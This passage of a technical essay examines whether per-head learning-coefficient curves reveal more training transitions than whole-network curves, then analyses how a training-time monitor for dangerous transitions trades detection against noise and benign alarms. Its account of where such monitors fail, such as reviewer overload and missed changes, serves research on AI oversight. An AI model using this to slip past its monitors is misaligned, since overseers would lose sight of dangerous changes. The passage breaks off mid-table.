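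Hong and Hong measured the model's output rather than its heads or weights. At each checkpoint, they had the model generate 30,000 characters, split the text into words, and counted a word as correct if it appeared in the training text. They tracked the average length of correct words, the number of different correct and incorrect words, and how evenly both kinds were spread through the text. They averaged the results over five training runs of 600 epochs. Several of these measures changed together at about epochs 230 to 250, when the model went from writing fragments to writing whole words. The average length of a correct word rose from 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and the variety of incorrect words peaked and then fell sharply.

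Hong and Hong treat the agreement between the measures as strong evidence of one real reorganisation. Some of this agreement is automatic. To measure evenness, they counted the correct words in each stretch of 21 words and divided the variance of these counts by their mean. Suppose each word is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others. The mean is then $21p$ and the variance is $21p(1-p)$, so the ratio is $1-p$. For incorrect words, it is $p$. As the model improves and $p$ rises, the first ratio falls from near 1 and the second climbs towards 1. That is the main pattern they report, and it requires nothing beyond a rising share of correct words. (It doesn't explain why the ratio for correct words briefly returned towards 1 during the transition.)

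Even these measures can give more than one count of transitions. The variety of correct words grew quickly over the first 100 epochs, levelled off until about epoch 250, and then accelerated again until about epoch 400. Dividing this curve at its plateaus could give several stages. Hong and Hong also tracked the word "you", which had its own S-shaped rise as the fragments "y" and "yo" became less common, and other words may have risen at other times.

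The count of one therefore describes how the model's output as a whole turned into words. Averaging over five runs would also blur any change that happened at different times in different runs. We can't tell from this whether the 48 heads changed together.

### How each head responds to each token

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) returned to the sixteen-head model in *Embryology of a Language Model* with an even finer measure, the susceptibility, which describes how one head affects the prediction of one token in one context. To estimate it, researchers sample weights around a checkpoint, as they do for the LLC, and check whether changes to the head that raise the overall loss tend to raise or lower the loss on that token, compared with the average token. The head normally supports the prediction if these changes raise the token's relative loss, and works against it if they lower it.

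A susceptibility is approximately the rate at which a head's wrLLC would change if a token became slightly more common in a given context. So it is not an independent check on the refined LLC, but it shows which tokens are responsible for a change in a head.

Each token in its context has sixteen susceptibilities, one per head. At step 900, 98.8% of the variation between tokens lay along a single axis, on which all the heads respond in the same direction. By the end of training, this had fallen to 95.2%, and the share left for differences between heads had grown from about 1% to 5%. This again fits a shared phase followed by specialisation.

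On this measure too, the induction circuit started to form early. The average susceptibilities for repeated sequences began to change slowly at around step 2,000 and changed faster from shortly before step 10,000, whereas the model's use of repeated sequences improved mostly in LM4. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out, an ability can emerge suddenly even if its mechanism develops gradually. A count based on behaviour may therefore include a transition that a count based on structure would miss, or date a transition thousands of steps later than a structural count would.

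Wang, Baker and colleagues also found that the model learned to treat spaces differently depending on how many spaces came before them, which the earlier studies had not described. The susceptibilities for spaces and line breaks began to shift at around step 1,000, and by step 9,000 some of these tokens formed a separate cluster on a two-dimensional map of all the tokens. The cluster had partly rejoined the rest by step 17,500. Nobody has worked out the mechanism, though many heads may contribute. One guess is that head 0:0's temporary attention to spaces is part of it.

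The study doesn't count transitions. Its maps show four checkpoints, all at or near the ends of stages that Hoogland and colleagues had already identified, so the maps can't reveal new stage boundaries. The space-counting structure would also be hard to count as a transition, because it formed over thousands of steps and has no clear date.

### Following features in larger models

Most of these networks are tiny, but *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) estimates susceptibilities in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion weights. It finds that groups of tokens from the 14-million-weight model remain recognisable in all of them. The comparison is between models of different sizes, so it doesn't show when the groups form during training.

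Other researchers track features, which are patterns of activity inside a network that often correspond to something a person can name, such as a grammatical construction. They usually find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to represent the model's activity as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) trains a separate autoencoder for every layer at every checkpoint, then pairs features from consecutive checkpoints that respond similarly to the same text. These pairs show when a feature appears and whether it survives to the end of training.

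In principle, such a method could produce thousands of dated events, but autoencoders are inconsistent. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. With a dictionary of 131,000 features for a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared. If features were equally hard to match between two checkpoints, most would seem to appear or disappear even if the model hadn't changed. The type of autoencoder used in the life-history study was among the less consistent ones.

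Using a single dictionary for several checkpoints reduces this problem. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) compared separate autoencoders with a shared dictionary on 32 checkpoints of a Pythia model with 160 million weights, looking at the matrix that turns the model's internal activity into predictions. Only the shared dictionary gave a consistent set of features across training. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) also uses a shared dictionary, on models with about a billion weights and two or three checkpoints at a time. In Pythia, detectors for word fragments faded while detectors for grammar emerged and grew stronger between 1 billion and 286 billion tokens of training. With so few checkpoints, the comparison shows which features changed but not whether they changed abruptly.

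Checkpoint spacing limits studies of attention heads too. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) examines how Pythia's heads come to distinguish the senses of ambiguous words. It uses all 154 available checkpoints for the smallest model but only 20 for the others.

In larger models, the one clear count of transitions is the same for individual layers as for the whole network. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) studied OLMo and Pythia models with at least a billion weights and measured how many dimensions their internal activity effectively uses. It found three phases, and the same three appeared in layers throughout the network. Some agreement is expected because each layer adds to the output of the layers before it. Individual attention heads could still follow separate schedules within those phases, but nobody appears to have published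 curves for single heads throughout training in models that large.

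## Which extra transitions are real and separate

The sixteen head curves contain more critical points than the one whole-network curve, which suggests that the network went through more transitions than its five stages. This conclusion assumes that the critical points aren't caused by error in the LLC estimates, that each marks a distinct change rather than the turning point of a slow drift, and that the same change isn't counted again when it appears in another head's curve. It also assumes there is a reason to count by head, since dividing the weights differently would give a different set of curves.

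### Sampling error

Noise alone can produce critical points. In a sequence of independent random numbers, each one except the first and last has a two-in-three chance of being a peak or a trough, so 100 checkpoints of pure noise would contain about 65 critical points. Smoothing removes most of these, but how many remain depends on the size of the noise.

Wang and colleagues ran four sampling chains for each refined estimate, against twenty for the main whole-network curve. If all chains vary equally, an average of four has a standard error about 2.2 times that of an average of twenty. An idealised calculation suggests that this is tolerable. In a quadratic bowl, the estimate from one random point has a standard deviation of at most $\sqrt{\hat\lambda}$, or 5.5 for a head with a value of 30. With these settings, the pull towards the checkpoint removes a tenth of a chain's displacement at each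 step, so 200 steps give about as much information as 20 independent points. Four chains then give a standard error of about 0.6, which is small next to head values of 20 to 50. The error can be much larger in real loss landscapes. Repeated estimates for the regression network had a spread of 4.2 even with ten chains of 5,000 steps each, although the values being estimated were also much larger.

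The chains for single heads also had no burn-in, an initial stretch that researchers discard because the chain hasn't yet moved far from its starting point. By contrast, *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) reports whole-network estimates from eight chains of 4,000 steps, with the first 2,500 discarded. Those chains need a longer burn-in because they settle far more slowly, with the pull removing less than a millionth of the displacement per step. For the head estimates, keeping the early steps lowers the result by about 3% in a nearly flat quadratic direction. The reduction is much the same at every checkpoint, so it is unlikely to create a peak.

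The effect of the shared random seeds is harder to assess. The head estimates follow Hoogland and colleagues in reusing the same seed at every checkpoint, which makes differences between checkpoints more precise. If the errors at two checkpoints have a correlation of 0.9, the error in their difference is less than a third of what it would be with independent noise. But the shared error remains in each estimate and can change slowly as the landscape changes. The curve will then bend smoothly without a real change in the head, so a smooth curve is not evidence that the estimates are accurate. If the heads also shared batches with one another, this error could bend several curves at the same time.

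Hoogland and colleagues compared shared seeds with fresh ones. The curve kept the same overall shape, and the difference was barely noticeable except towards the end of training. This is reassuring about critical points in the middle of training, but less so about small movements in LM5.

### Checkpoints that are not at a minimum

More sampling can't fix every problem. A head in the middle of training is usually on a slope instead of at a minimum, so some of the nearby points have a lower loss than the checkpoint. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, works out the effect for a loss that is exactly linear near the checkpoint. If $g$ is the gradient, the usual formula gives

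$$\hat\lambda = -\frac{(n\beta)^2}{\gamma}\,\lVert g\rVert^2.$$

With the settings for single heads, this is $-4.5\,\lVert g\rVert^2$. A gradient of length 1 across a head's weights could lower the head's estimate by up to 4.5 (curvature reduces the effect). If the head then finished learning and its gradient shrank to zero, the estimate would rise by the same amount, even if the curvature around the head's weights hadn't changed. Wang and colleagues don't report gradients for the heads, so the size of this error is unknown.

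Cai also trained five small networks to recognise handwritten digits and measured each of them in several ways. Most of these measurements subtract a reference loss, which is $\ell(w^*)$ in the usual formula. At a minimum there is an obvious choice of reference, but on a slope there isn't. An alternative uses the variance of the loss along the chain. In the idealised case, the excess loss has variance $\lambda/(n\beta)^2$, so multiplying the variance by $(n\beta)^2$ recovers $\lambda$ without any reference. The averages over the five networks were:

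| Measurement | Epoch 1 | Epoch 40 | Epoch 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average loss, minus the checkpoint's own loss | −3,161 | 253 | 373 |
| Average loss, minus the lowest loss on the chain | 235 | 117 | 91 |
| Average loss, minus the lowest loss on the final checkpoint's chain | 4,323 | 503 | 91 |
| Variance of the loss | 3,084 | 801 | 559 |
| Variance of the loss, with batch noise removed | 1,385 | 180 | 228 |

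Only the last measurement falls and then rises, reaching its lowest point between epochs 37 and 49 in all five networks. Wang and colleagues' method, with the checkpoint's own loss as the reference, gives a rising curve, and the other three give falling ones. So whether the same training runs appear to have a critical point depends on which reasonable measurement is used.

Some of this disagreement doesn't carry over to the attention heads, because their curves use averages, which batch noise doesn't shift. Batch noise does inflate variances, and it made up 77.5% of the uncorrected variance at epoch 40. The corrected turning point is also uncertain. The late rise appeared in 19 of 20 combinations of network and sampling radius, but it disappeared when Cai removed the linear part of the loss. Cai therefore treats the curve as a radius-dependent diagnostic and doesn't call it an LLC.

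In the linear example, a slope lowers the average-based estimate and raises the variance-based one by the same amount. So if both curves for a head peaked at the same checkpoint, a changing slope would be an unlikely explanation. The same chains could provide both estimates, with some extra evaluations of the loss.

Estimates on a slope may also be meaningful for a deeper reason. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that the sampling may in effect measure a different loss landscape, one in which the current weights are at a flat point. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) proves a related result. Suppose that replacing the real data distribution with a simplified one hardly changes the gradient near the checkpoint. Two sampling chains, one for each distribution, then stay close with high probability, provided that they start at the same point, receive the same random noise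 and use large enough batches. An estimate on real text could therefore amount to an estimate on simpler text whose patterns the model has already learned. The theorem doesn't by itself show that the weights are at a minimum for that simpler text.

### Missing ground truth

The true LLC of an attention head isn't known, so researchers have to test sampling methods on models whose LLC is known. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) built a benchmark from deep linear networks and compared how well five sampling algorithms recovered the known LLC. Lau and colleagues had also used these networks. The best algorithm was a version of SGLD that rescales each weight's steps according to the recent size of its gradients. The published head curves come from plain SGLD, so a better sampler might change them.

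The benchmark is necessary because no proof shows that these samplers work in degenerate landscapes. The standard proofs require the gradient to grow no faster than linearly with distance. In a deep linear network with $N$ layers, the loss is a polynomial of degree $2N$ in the weights, so with just two layers the gradient can grow like the cube of the distance, and the basic Langevin algorithm can diverge. Hitchcock and Hoogland find that the samplers nevertheless recover useful information close to the starting point, and they call this an open theoretical problem. Their tests use weights that are exactly at a minimum, so good results there don't answer Cai's objection.

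An inaccurate estimate can still put critical points in the right place. If the estimate were the same increasing function of the true value at every checkpoint, every peak and trough would stay where it was. Wang and colleagues claim that the estimates rank two heads correctly, but that is not quite enough to trust a peak in one head's curve. For that, we need the estimates to rank that head's checkpoints correctly.

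There is a little evidence on this from the regression network. Hoogland and colleagues estimated the LLC at selected checkpoints with two slightly different definitions of the loss, and the order of the checkpoints by estimated LLC was the same under both. But they warn that sampling settings that work well at the end can produce wildly diverging estimates earlier in training.

### Agreement with other measurements

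Methods with different weaknesses give similar results, which is the best reply to these doubts. At the end of training, ranking the heads by wrLLC gives nearly the same order as ranking them by how much harm it does to replace each head's output with its output on other text. Ranking them by Hessian trace also gives a similar order. Replacing a head's output doesn't involve sampling weights, so a sampling error is unlikely to explain why the first two rankings agree.

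That agreement concerns the final heights of the curves. Agreement in timing matters more for transitions, and Wang and colleagues also found some of it. Disabling the two previous-token heads becomes more harmful during LM4, and their Hessian traces stay on a plateau until their connections with the induction heads are strongest. The current-token head's Hessian plateau ends at about the time its connections with the second layer peak. However, the Hessian curves are noisy, and their plateaus are much harder to date than the peaks in the wrLLC curves.

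The head groups from the original run also classify most heads correctly in three new runs, which would be very unlikely if the groups reflected only random noise. But every run used the same estimator, so a systematic error could repeat in all of them.

This evidence makes the broad rises and falls of the head curves credible, along with the critical points that another kind of measurement supports. A small wobble late in training that appears only in an LLC curve is much less credible.

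### Transition or gradual drift

Even a perfectly measured critical point needn't be a transition. Suppose a head initially gains complexity at a rate of 10 per unit of log time, and this rate falls in inverse proportion to the step number, while the head loses complexity at a steady rate of 2. Its curve peaks when the step number has grown fivefold, because the gain has then fallen to 2, but nothing special happens in the head at that moment. If the steady loss were 3, the peak would come after 3.3-fold growth. The curves for multigram heads, which rise early and start to fall after LM2, could have peaks of this kind.

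Singular learning theory gives transitions a sharper meaning, at least for Bayesian learning, in which a learner assigns a probability to every setting of the weights and updates it as data arrives. Each region of weight space has a free energy of roughly

$$F = n\ell + \lambda \log n,$$

where $n$ is the number of data samples, $\ell$ is the loss at the region's minimum and $\lambda$ is its LLC. Regions with lower free energy get more probability. Suppose region B has a loss 0.01 lower than region A but an LLC that is 5 higher. With little data, the simpler region A is favoured. The two are equal when $0.01n = 5\log n$, at about 4,170 samples. The odds are about 38 to 1 in favour of A at 3,750 samples and 46 to 1 in favour of B at 4,600. A 10% change in the amount of data either way is enough to settle the matter, so this is a real transition by any standard.

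Gradient descent is not Bayesian learning, and Hoogland and colleagues say the general connection between the two is not yet understood. The example describes a rise in the LLC, but many peaks in the head curves mark the beginning of a fall, and they call a full theoretical account of falling stages an open problem. They also expect changes in larger models to be more gradual.

Without a theory to settle the question, a detection rule would have to compare a smooth-drift model of each head's curve with one that adds a step of definite midpoint, height and width. Adding the step should improve predictions for checkpoints left out of the fit. The step's height should exceed the spread of estimates made with fresh random seeds, and its width should be small compared with the quieter periods on either side.

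Anyone applying the rule must also choose the time axis beforehand. In a 50,000-step run, a change that lasts from step 10,000 to the end takes up 80% of a linear axis but only 15% of a logarithmic axis that starts at step 1. It would also be sensible to test the rule on simulated drifts with realistic noise, to learn how often it detects an abrupt step that isn't there.

No one has tested the four documented additions to the five-stage account this way, but they probably would not all do equally well. The second induction head is the most likely to pass, because the in-context learning score drops separately for it. The current-token head's connections rise and fall steeply, which also looks like a transition. The multigram circuit starts to form near the end of LM3 and keeps developing for a long time, so it might count as drift. The published evidence on head 0:0 isn't detailed enough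 to tell.

### One event in several curves

Some real, abrupt critical points will still be duplicates. The multigram circuit involves eleven heads, so this one reorganisation could add eleven critical points to a count. Counting the different schedules on which the heads change would be a better guide to the number of separate transitions than counting the heads.

The clusterings give a rough idea of that number. Wang and colleagues settled on three or four groups of curves in the first layer and two or four in the second. If every group follows one schedule, the sixteen curves contain between five and eight. Wang and colleagues don't make this inference themselves, and it has several weaknesses:

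- They chose the numbers of groups by eye, and different choices would give a different range.
- The algorithms compare whole curves, not the dates of critical points. Even with four groups in the second layer, the two induction heads stay together, although they formed thousands of steps apart. They separate only when the number of groups increases further. Two heads that change at the same time could also land in different groups because their curves have different shapes.
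- The algorithms handled each layer separately, so a circuit that spans both layers appears twice. Joining the groups that belong to the induction circuit, and those that belong to the multigram circuit, could reduce five schedules to three. But the previous-token heads begin to form before the induction heads, so joining them might hide a real delay.
- One schedule can include several changes, such as a rapid rise followed much later by a fall.

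The top of this range and the minimum number of documented changes are both eight, but the two figures count different things, so neither is evidence for the other.

A less subjective method starts from the correlations between the curves. Put the correlations between all pairs of heads in a table, and let $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_{16}$ be its eigenvalues. The effective number of independent curves is then

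$$K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \mu_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \mu_i^2}.$$

$K_{\text{eff}}$ is 16 if the curves are uncorrelated and 1 if they all have the same shape. Suppose heads of the same type in the same layer had identical schedules, and all other pairs were uncorrelated. The nonzero eigenvalues would be the group sizes (5, 2 and 1 in the first layer, 6 and 2 in the second), and $K_{\text{eff}}$ would be $256/70$, or about 3.7. This is less than the number of groups, five, because the two largest groups contain 11 of the 16 heads. A correlation of 0.5 between every pair would give a similar value, 3.4.

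The head curves all rise early in training, so the calculation should use their slopes minus the average slope. Otherwise the shared rise would make nearly all the heads appear to follow one schedule. Wang and colleagues have published additional data from their study, which may be enough for this calculation.

Correlation can't show that two changes are the same event, since separate events may coincide. Interfering with training is a stronger test. If researchers prevent one change and the other still happens on time, the two are separate. Chen and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on BERT, and the results suggested that the second step depended on the first.

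Comparing training runs is a weaker version of the same test. Two of Wang and colleagues' four runs produced only one induction head, so the first induction head can form without a second. This is a good reason to count the formation of heads 1:6 and 1:7 as two events, even though both heads do induction.

### Whether the head is the right unit

The count also depends on how researchers group the weights. The two induction heads gave two critical points when measured separately but only one when measured as a pair. Dividing the weights more finely could change the count again. Each head has one set of weights that determines where it attends and another that determines what it copies. Measuring these sets separately would turn sixteen curves into thirty-two, and one set might well change before the other.

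There are good reasons not to measure much smaller pieces. A head's attention depends on its query and key matrices only through their product, so doubling every number in one matrix and halving every number in the other has no effect on what the head does. A curve for a single query weight would therefore depend partly on an arbitrary choice of scale, but a curve for the whole head or either of its halves would not. Smaller pieces are also harder to measure. In the idealised calculation above, splitting a head into two equal halves makes the relative sampling error of each about 1.4 times as large.

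The count wouldn't keep growing as the components got smaller. At the limit, each weight would be its own component. The exact LLC of a single weight at a minimum is 1/2 for any positive curvature, so most of the three million exact curves would probably be flat for most of training, and nearly all the transitions would disappear. Estimated curves would still move with the curvature, but those movements wouldn't be changes in the exact LLC. Kangaslahti and colleagues similarly found almost no late breakthroughs when they divided the loss by individual weight.

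There is no reason to expect the raw number of critical points to level off as the network is divided into smaller components. The number of events might level off if researchers counted critical points that occur together and depend on one another as a single event. They could check by counting events by layer, by head and by half-head. If the half-heads only repeated changes already visible in whole heads, measuring whole heads would be enough for this network. The count would still depend on how close in time two changes must be to count as one. The induction heads are two events with a tolerance of 1,000 steps, but one event with a tolerance of 10,000.

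## How the larger count changes a monitor's alarm rate

After training, researchers can take their time deciding which critical points belong to one event, but a monitor that runs during training must either raise an alarm or not at every checkpoint, and each alarm takes up someone's time. With sixteen head curves, the monitor has sixteen chances to raise an alarm at each checkpoint, compared with one for the whole-network curve. Some of the extra alarms will be noise alarms, caused by estimation error, and others will be benign alarms, caused by real but harmless transitions. A stricter threshold removes most of the noise alarms with little downside, but it removes very few of the benign ones.

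The calculations below use a simple monitor. At each checkpoint, it takes the difference between each curve's newest estimate and the value predicted from its recent trend, then divides by the typical size of the estimation error. A curve sets off an alarm if this score is above a threshold. Unlike the plateau rule, this monitor needs only past checkpoints.

### Noise alarms grow with the number of curves

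Let $\alpha$ be the probability that a curve's score exceeds the threshold at a given checkpoint when nothing in the network has changed. With $m$ curves and $T$ checkpoints, the expected number of noise alarms per run is

$$m\,\alpha\,T.$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.01 and there are 100 checkpoints, one curve gives an average of one noise alarm per run, and 16 curves give an average of 16. These averages hold even if the errors in different heads are related, because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values.

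Dependence does affect how the alarms bunch together. If the heads' errors are independent, the chance that at least one head sets off an alarm at a given checkpoint is

$$1-(1-\alpha)^m = 1-0.99^{16} \approx 14.9\%.$$

About 15 of the 100 checkpoints would then need a review. If all sixteen heads had identical errors, the chance of an alarm at a given checkpoint would be only 1%, but all sixteen heads would raise it together. The expected number of head alarms would still be 16, but the expected number of checkpoints to review would fall from about 15 to 1. Real head estimates probably lie between these extremes, especially if the heads share batches of text. Shared random seeds have a similar effect over time, so a curve that is above the threshold at one checkpoint is likely to be above it at the next.

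Frequent checkpoints also add noise alarms. The language model's run has 500 checkpoints at the spacing that Hoogland and colleagues mostly used. The same $\alpha$ would give 5 noise alarms for the whole-network curve and 80 for the sixteen heads. Saving fewer checkpoints reduces the number of noise alarms but risks missing a short stage such as LM3.

### A stricter threshold is cheap, but hard to calibrate

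The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides $\alpha$ by the number of tests. With sixteen heads, each head gets an $\alpha$ of 0.01/16, or 0.000625, and the expected number of noise alarms falls from 16 back to 1. The chance of any noise alarm at a given checkpoint is then at most 1%. This holds whether or not the errors are independent, because the probability that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their probabilities.

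If the errors follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and the monitor tests only for rises, dividing $\alpha$ by 16, from 0.01 to 0.000625, raises the threshold only from 2.33 to about 3.23 standard errors. The table also gives the chance of an alarm when a real change raises one head's score by 4.

| Number of curves | $\alpha$ for each curve | Threshold | Chance of detecting a rise of 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
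| 1 | 0.01 | 2.33 | 95% |
| 16 | 0.000625 | 3.23 | 78% |
| 1,000 | 0.00001 | 4.26 | 40% |
| 10,000 | 0.000001 | 4.75 | 23% |

For sixteen heads, the correction removes fifteen of every sixteen alarms caused by noise and lowers the chance of detection from 95% to 78%. For thousands of heads, it lowers the chance of detecting a barely visible change further, although a rise of 6 would still set off an alarm 89% of the time with 10,000 curves. Looking for falls as well as rises doubles the number of tests but raises the sixteen-head threshold only from 3.23 to 3.42.

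These thresholds assume the errors are Gaussian far into the tail, where few measurements land. Without that assumption, someone has to measure the noise-alarm rate on training runs known to be harmless. If a rule gives no alarms in $N$ independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about $3/N$. Confirming a rate below 0.01 for one curve therefore takes about 300 checkpoints without an alarm, or three runs of 100. Confirming a rate below 0.000625 for one head takes about 4,800, or 48 runs, and more if errors at neighbouring checkpoints are related.

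Wang (2026), in *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, ran into this problem with a real monitor. It follows five statistics of a small language model's internal activity during further training, each in both directions, which makes ten tests. Each test keeps a running sum of how far its statistic has strayed from a healthy baseline:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - 0.5),$$

where $z_t$ is the latest deviation in standard deviations. (For falls, the sign of $z_t$ is reversed.) Small deviations die away because of the subtracted 0.5, while persistent ones accumulate. The target was a 5% chance of a false alarm per run, so the correction allowed each test 0.5%.

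Wang trained three copies of the model for 300 steps, then split each into a healthy branch and three damaged ones. The damage came from an excessive learning rate, from repeating the same eight examples, or from switching to mathematics problems at a high learning rate. The monitor's thresholds for each copy came from the healthy branches of the other two. The monitor detected all nine damaged branches within 60 steps of the split, but also raised an alarm on all three healthy branches.

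With two healthy runs for calibration, each test's measured false-alarm rate could only be 0, 1/2 or 1, which is too coarse to verify a rate of 0.5%. In a simulation with twelve independent statistics, Wang set the thresholds so that two calibration runs gave no false alarms. On new data, at least one of the twelve statistics raised a false alarm 98.5% of the time.

Most of the error in Wang's real runs came from steady differences between runs rather than noise within a run. One copy's healthy value for a measure of effective dimension was 814.2, while the others had 812.9 and 813.1, and the standard deviation was 0.5. A steady offset of about 2.4 standard deviations adds 1.9 to the running sum at each measurement, enough to pass a threshold of 12 after seven measurements even if no transition occurs. Measuring each branch against its own starting value removed one of the three false alarms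 but not the other two. Head curves could easily have the same problem, since they also differ somewhat between runs.

### Sixteen tests or one sum

A designer could instead add the sixteen head curves together and test only the total. This test would use the lower threshold of 2.33, but the total contains the errors of all sixteen heads. If those errors are independent and equally large, they partly cancel, and the standard error of the total is $\sqrt{16} = 4$ times that of one head. A change confined to one head has the same absolute size in the total, so a rise of 4 standard errors in the head becomes a rise of only 1 standard error in the total.

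The total does better when a change is spread thinly over many heads, because the individual rises add up faster than the errors do.

| Change | Chance of an alarm from the total | Chance of an alarm from sixteen corrected tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One head rises by 4 | 9% | 78% |
| Four heads rise by 2 each | 37% | 37% |
| All sixteen heads rise by 1 each | 95% | 19% |

When a rise of 4 in one head cancels a fall of 4 in another, sixteen two-sided tests, one per head, would still detect at least one of the two changes about 92% of the time. Statisticians have also developed methods for detecting changes in many data streams at once, which give designers options between a single test on the total and a separate test for each head.

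The comparison is a little unfair to the whole-network measurement, which doesn't have to be built by adding up sixteen separate estimates. Researchers could use the computing needed for sixteen head estimates, at four sampling chains each, to run 64 chains on the whole network. In the idealised quadratic bowl, the extra chains would exactly cancel the fourfold increase in sampling error. But they wouldn't remove real movements in fifteen of the heads, which can still hide a change in the sixteenth.

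### Why correction leaves benign alarms in place

The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of an alarm when nothing has changed, but it does not reduce the number of harmless changes. Suppose the formation of an ordinary induction head raises its curve's score by 8. The score will almost certainly exceed both the uncorrected and corrected thresholds. A threshold of 9 would usually suppress this alarm, but it would also reduce the chance of detecting a dangerous rise of 4 to less than one in a million.

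More accurate estimates can add benign alarms. With four chains, a harmless change that raises a head's score by 1 pushes it past the corrected threshold about 1% of the time. With 64 chains, the estimation error is four times smaller, so the same change raises the score by 4 and triggers an alarm 78% of the time. The noise-alarm rate doesn't change, because the score is already measured relative to the estimation error.

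Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, deliberately produced benign alarms. Howe trained two-layer transformers on artificial languages and used the formation of a previous-token head as a warning that the model was about to learn induction. In thirty ordinary runs, the warning came a median of 975 steps before the model could continue repeated sequences. Fifteen other runs, in which induction was impossible because the text contained no repetition or the model had only one layer, produced no false alarms.

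Howe then designed a language in which the previous token helps to predict the next one even without repetition. Previous-token heads formed in all ten runs in which the model couldn't learn induction, and all ten set off the alarm. A stricter statistical test wouldn't help, since the heads were real. It did help to also require early signs of copying in the model's output at the same checkpoint. The combined rule gave no false alarms in 33 runs where induction was blocked, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%. The models were small and the languages artificial, but this is the clearest published example of a monitor correctly detecting a circuit and still giving a false alarm about an ability.

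People can also mistake benign alarms for noise. *Early Warning Signals Appear Long Before Dropping Out* (2026) looked for statistical signs of instability in students' scores on mathematics exercises. Almost 78% of the students with early signals later moved to a distinctly different level of performance, so most of the signals preceded a real change, even though they looked like false alarms when no dropout followed. If researchers had treated these signals as noise, they might have worked on better estimates, which would not have reduced the number of alarms.

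Monitoring the sixteen heads separately would probably produce more harmless alarms than there are harmless events, because one event can appear in several heads' curves. Merging alarms from heads that change together would reduce the excess by an amount that depends on the effective number of schedules.

### A worked example

How much the extra alarms matter depends on how many more dangerous changes the finer monitor detects. The numbers here are invented, because nobody has measured them. Suppose each training run contains one dangerous transition, and correction has made noise alarms rare enough to ignore. A whole-network monitor raises five benign alarms per run, about one per stage, and has a 10% chance of detecting the dangerous transition. A per-head monitor raises three benign alarms for each of sixteen heads, or 48, and has an 80% chance. (The detection rates are close to those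 in the table above for a rise in one head.)

| | Whole network | Sixteen heads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benign alarms per run | 5 | 48 |
| Chance of detecting the dangerous transition | 10% | 80% |
| Expected alarms per run | 5.1 | 48.8 |
| Dangerous share of alarms | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Alarms reviewed per dangerous transition detected | 51 | 61 |

With the larger count, detection improves eightfold, but precision, the share of alarms raised by dangerous transitions, hardly changes. At four hours per review, the time spent reviewing alarms rises almost tenfold, from about 20 hours per run to about 195.

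Let $p$ be the chance that a run contains a dangerous transition, $d$ the chance that the monitor detects it, and $B$ the number of benign alarms per run. The dangerous share of the expected alarms is then

$$\frac{p\,d}{p\,d+B}.$$

When benign alarms greatly outnumber dangerous ones, precision is close to $pd/B$. It therefore stays roughly constant if detection grows in proportion to benign alarms. In the example, detection grows by a factor of 8 and benign alarms by a factor of 9.6. These factors depend on the example's inputs.

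| Change to the example | Dangerous share, whole network | Dangerous share, per head |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| No Bonferroni correction, adding 1 and 16 noise alarms | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Only one run in 100 contains a dangerous transition | 0.020% | 0.017% |
| The whole-network monitor detects it 40% of the time | 7.4% | 1.6% |
| The per-head monitor detects it only 20% of the time | 2.0% | 0.41% |
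| The network has 1,000 heads, with three benign alarms each | 2.0% | 0.027% |
| Merging related alarms leaves 8 benign alarms from the heads | 2.0% | 9.1% |

Noise makes little difference here. Without any correction, the share of the per-head monitor's alarms that flag dangerous transitions falls only from 1.6% to 1.2%, because most of its alarms are benign anyway. When dangerous transitions are rare, the precision of both monitors falls by a factor of about 100. Someone would then have to review about 5,000 alarms from the whole-network monitor, or 6,000 from the per-head monitor, to find one dangerous transition.

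The per-head monitor does much worse than the whole-network monitor when its detection rate is only slightly higher. This would happen if the dangerous change were broad enough to appear in the whole-network curve, or if it were nearly invisible in the head curves too. Precision also falls as the number of heads grows, because benign alarms keep increasing while detection can't exceed 100%. With 1,000 heads and perfect detection, only 0.033% of alarms would be for dangerous changes. Many of the benign alarms could be duplicates from redundant heads, but reviewers would still have to check them all unless the monitor merged them.

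The last row of the table shows how much merging could help. If merging reduced the benign alarms to eight, the minimum number of documented changes in the sixteen-head run, precision would be more than four times that of the whole-network monitor. No published method achieves this on the head curves, and a poorly designed one could merge the dangerous change with a harmless one.

Whether the tenfold increase in work is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed danger would do. In the original example, the per-head monitor adds 43.7 alarms per run and raises the chance of detection by 70 percentage points. If every run contains a danger, that is about 62 extra reviews for each extra detection, which may be worthwhile for a danger serious enough to justify monitoring at all. If only one run in 100 contains such a danger, each extra detection takes more than 6,000 extra reviews.

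The calculation also assumes that reviewers always recognise the dangerous change when they examine its alarm. Tired reviewers with 49 alarms to examine might miss it. If reviewers recognised every dangerous change among the whole-network monitor's five alarms but only one in eight among the per-head monitor's, they would find the same number with either monitor.

### Measured false-alarm rates

Nobody appears to have published a false-alarm rate for a monitor based on the LLC, either for a whole network or for single heads. Researchers have measured false-alarm rates for other kinds of training monitors, mostly in 2026. These studies define false alarms differently, and their rates usually combine noise alarms with benign ones.

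In *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026) tested an alarm for grokking, in which a network fits its training examples and only much later begins to succeed on new ones. Their monitor tracks the probabilities that a small transformer gives to the correct answers in an arithmetic task, and raises an alarm when a simple model of how those probabilities change suddenly fits badly. They tried several alarm rules on five runs that grokked and twelve that didn't.

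| Rule | Grokking runs with an alarm | Other runs with an alarm | Share of alarmed runs that grokked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
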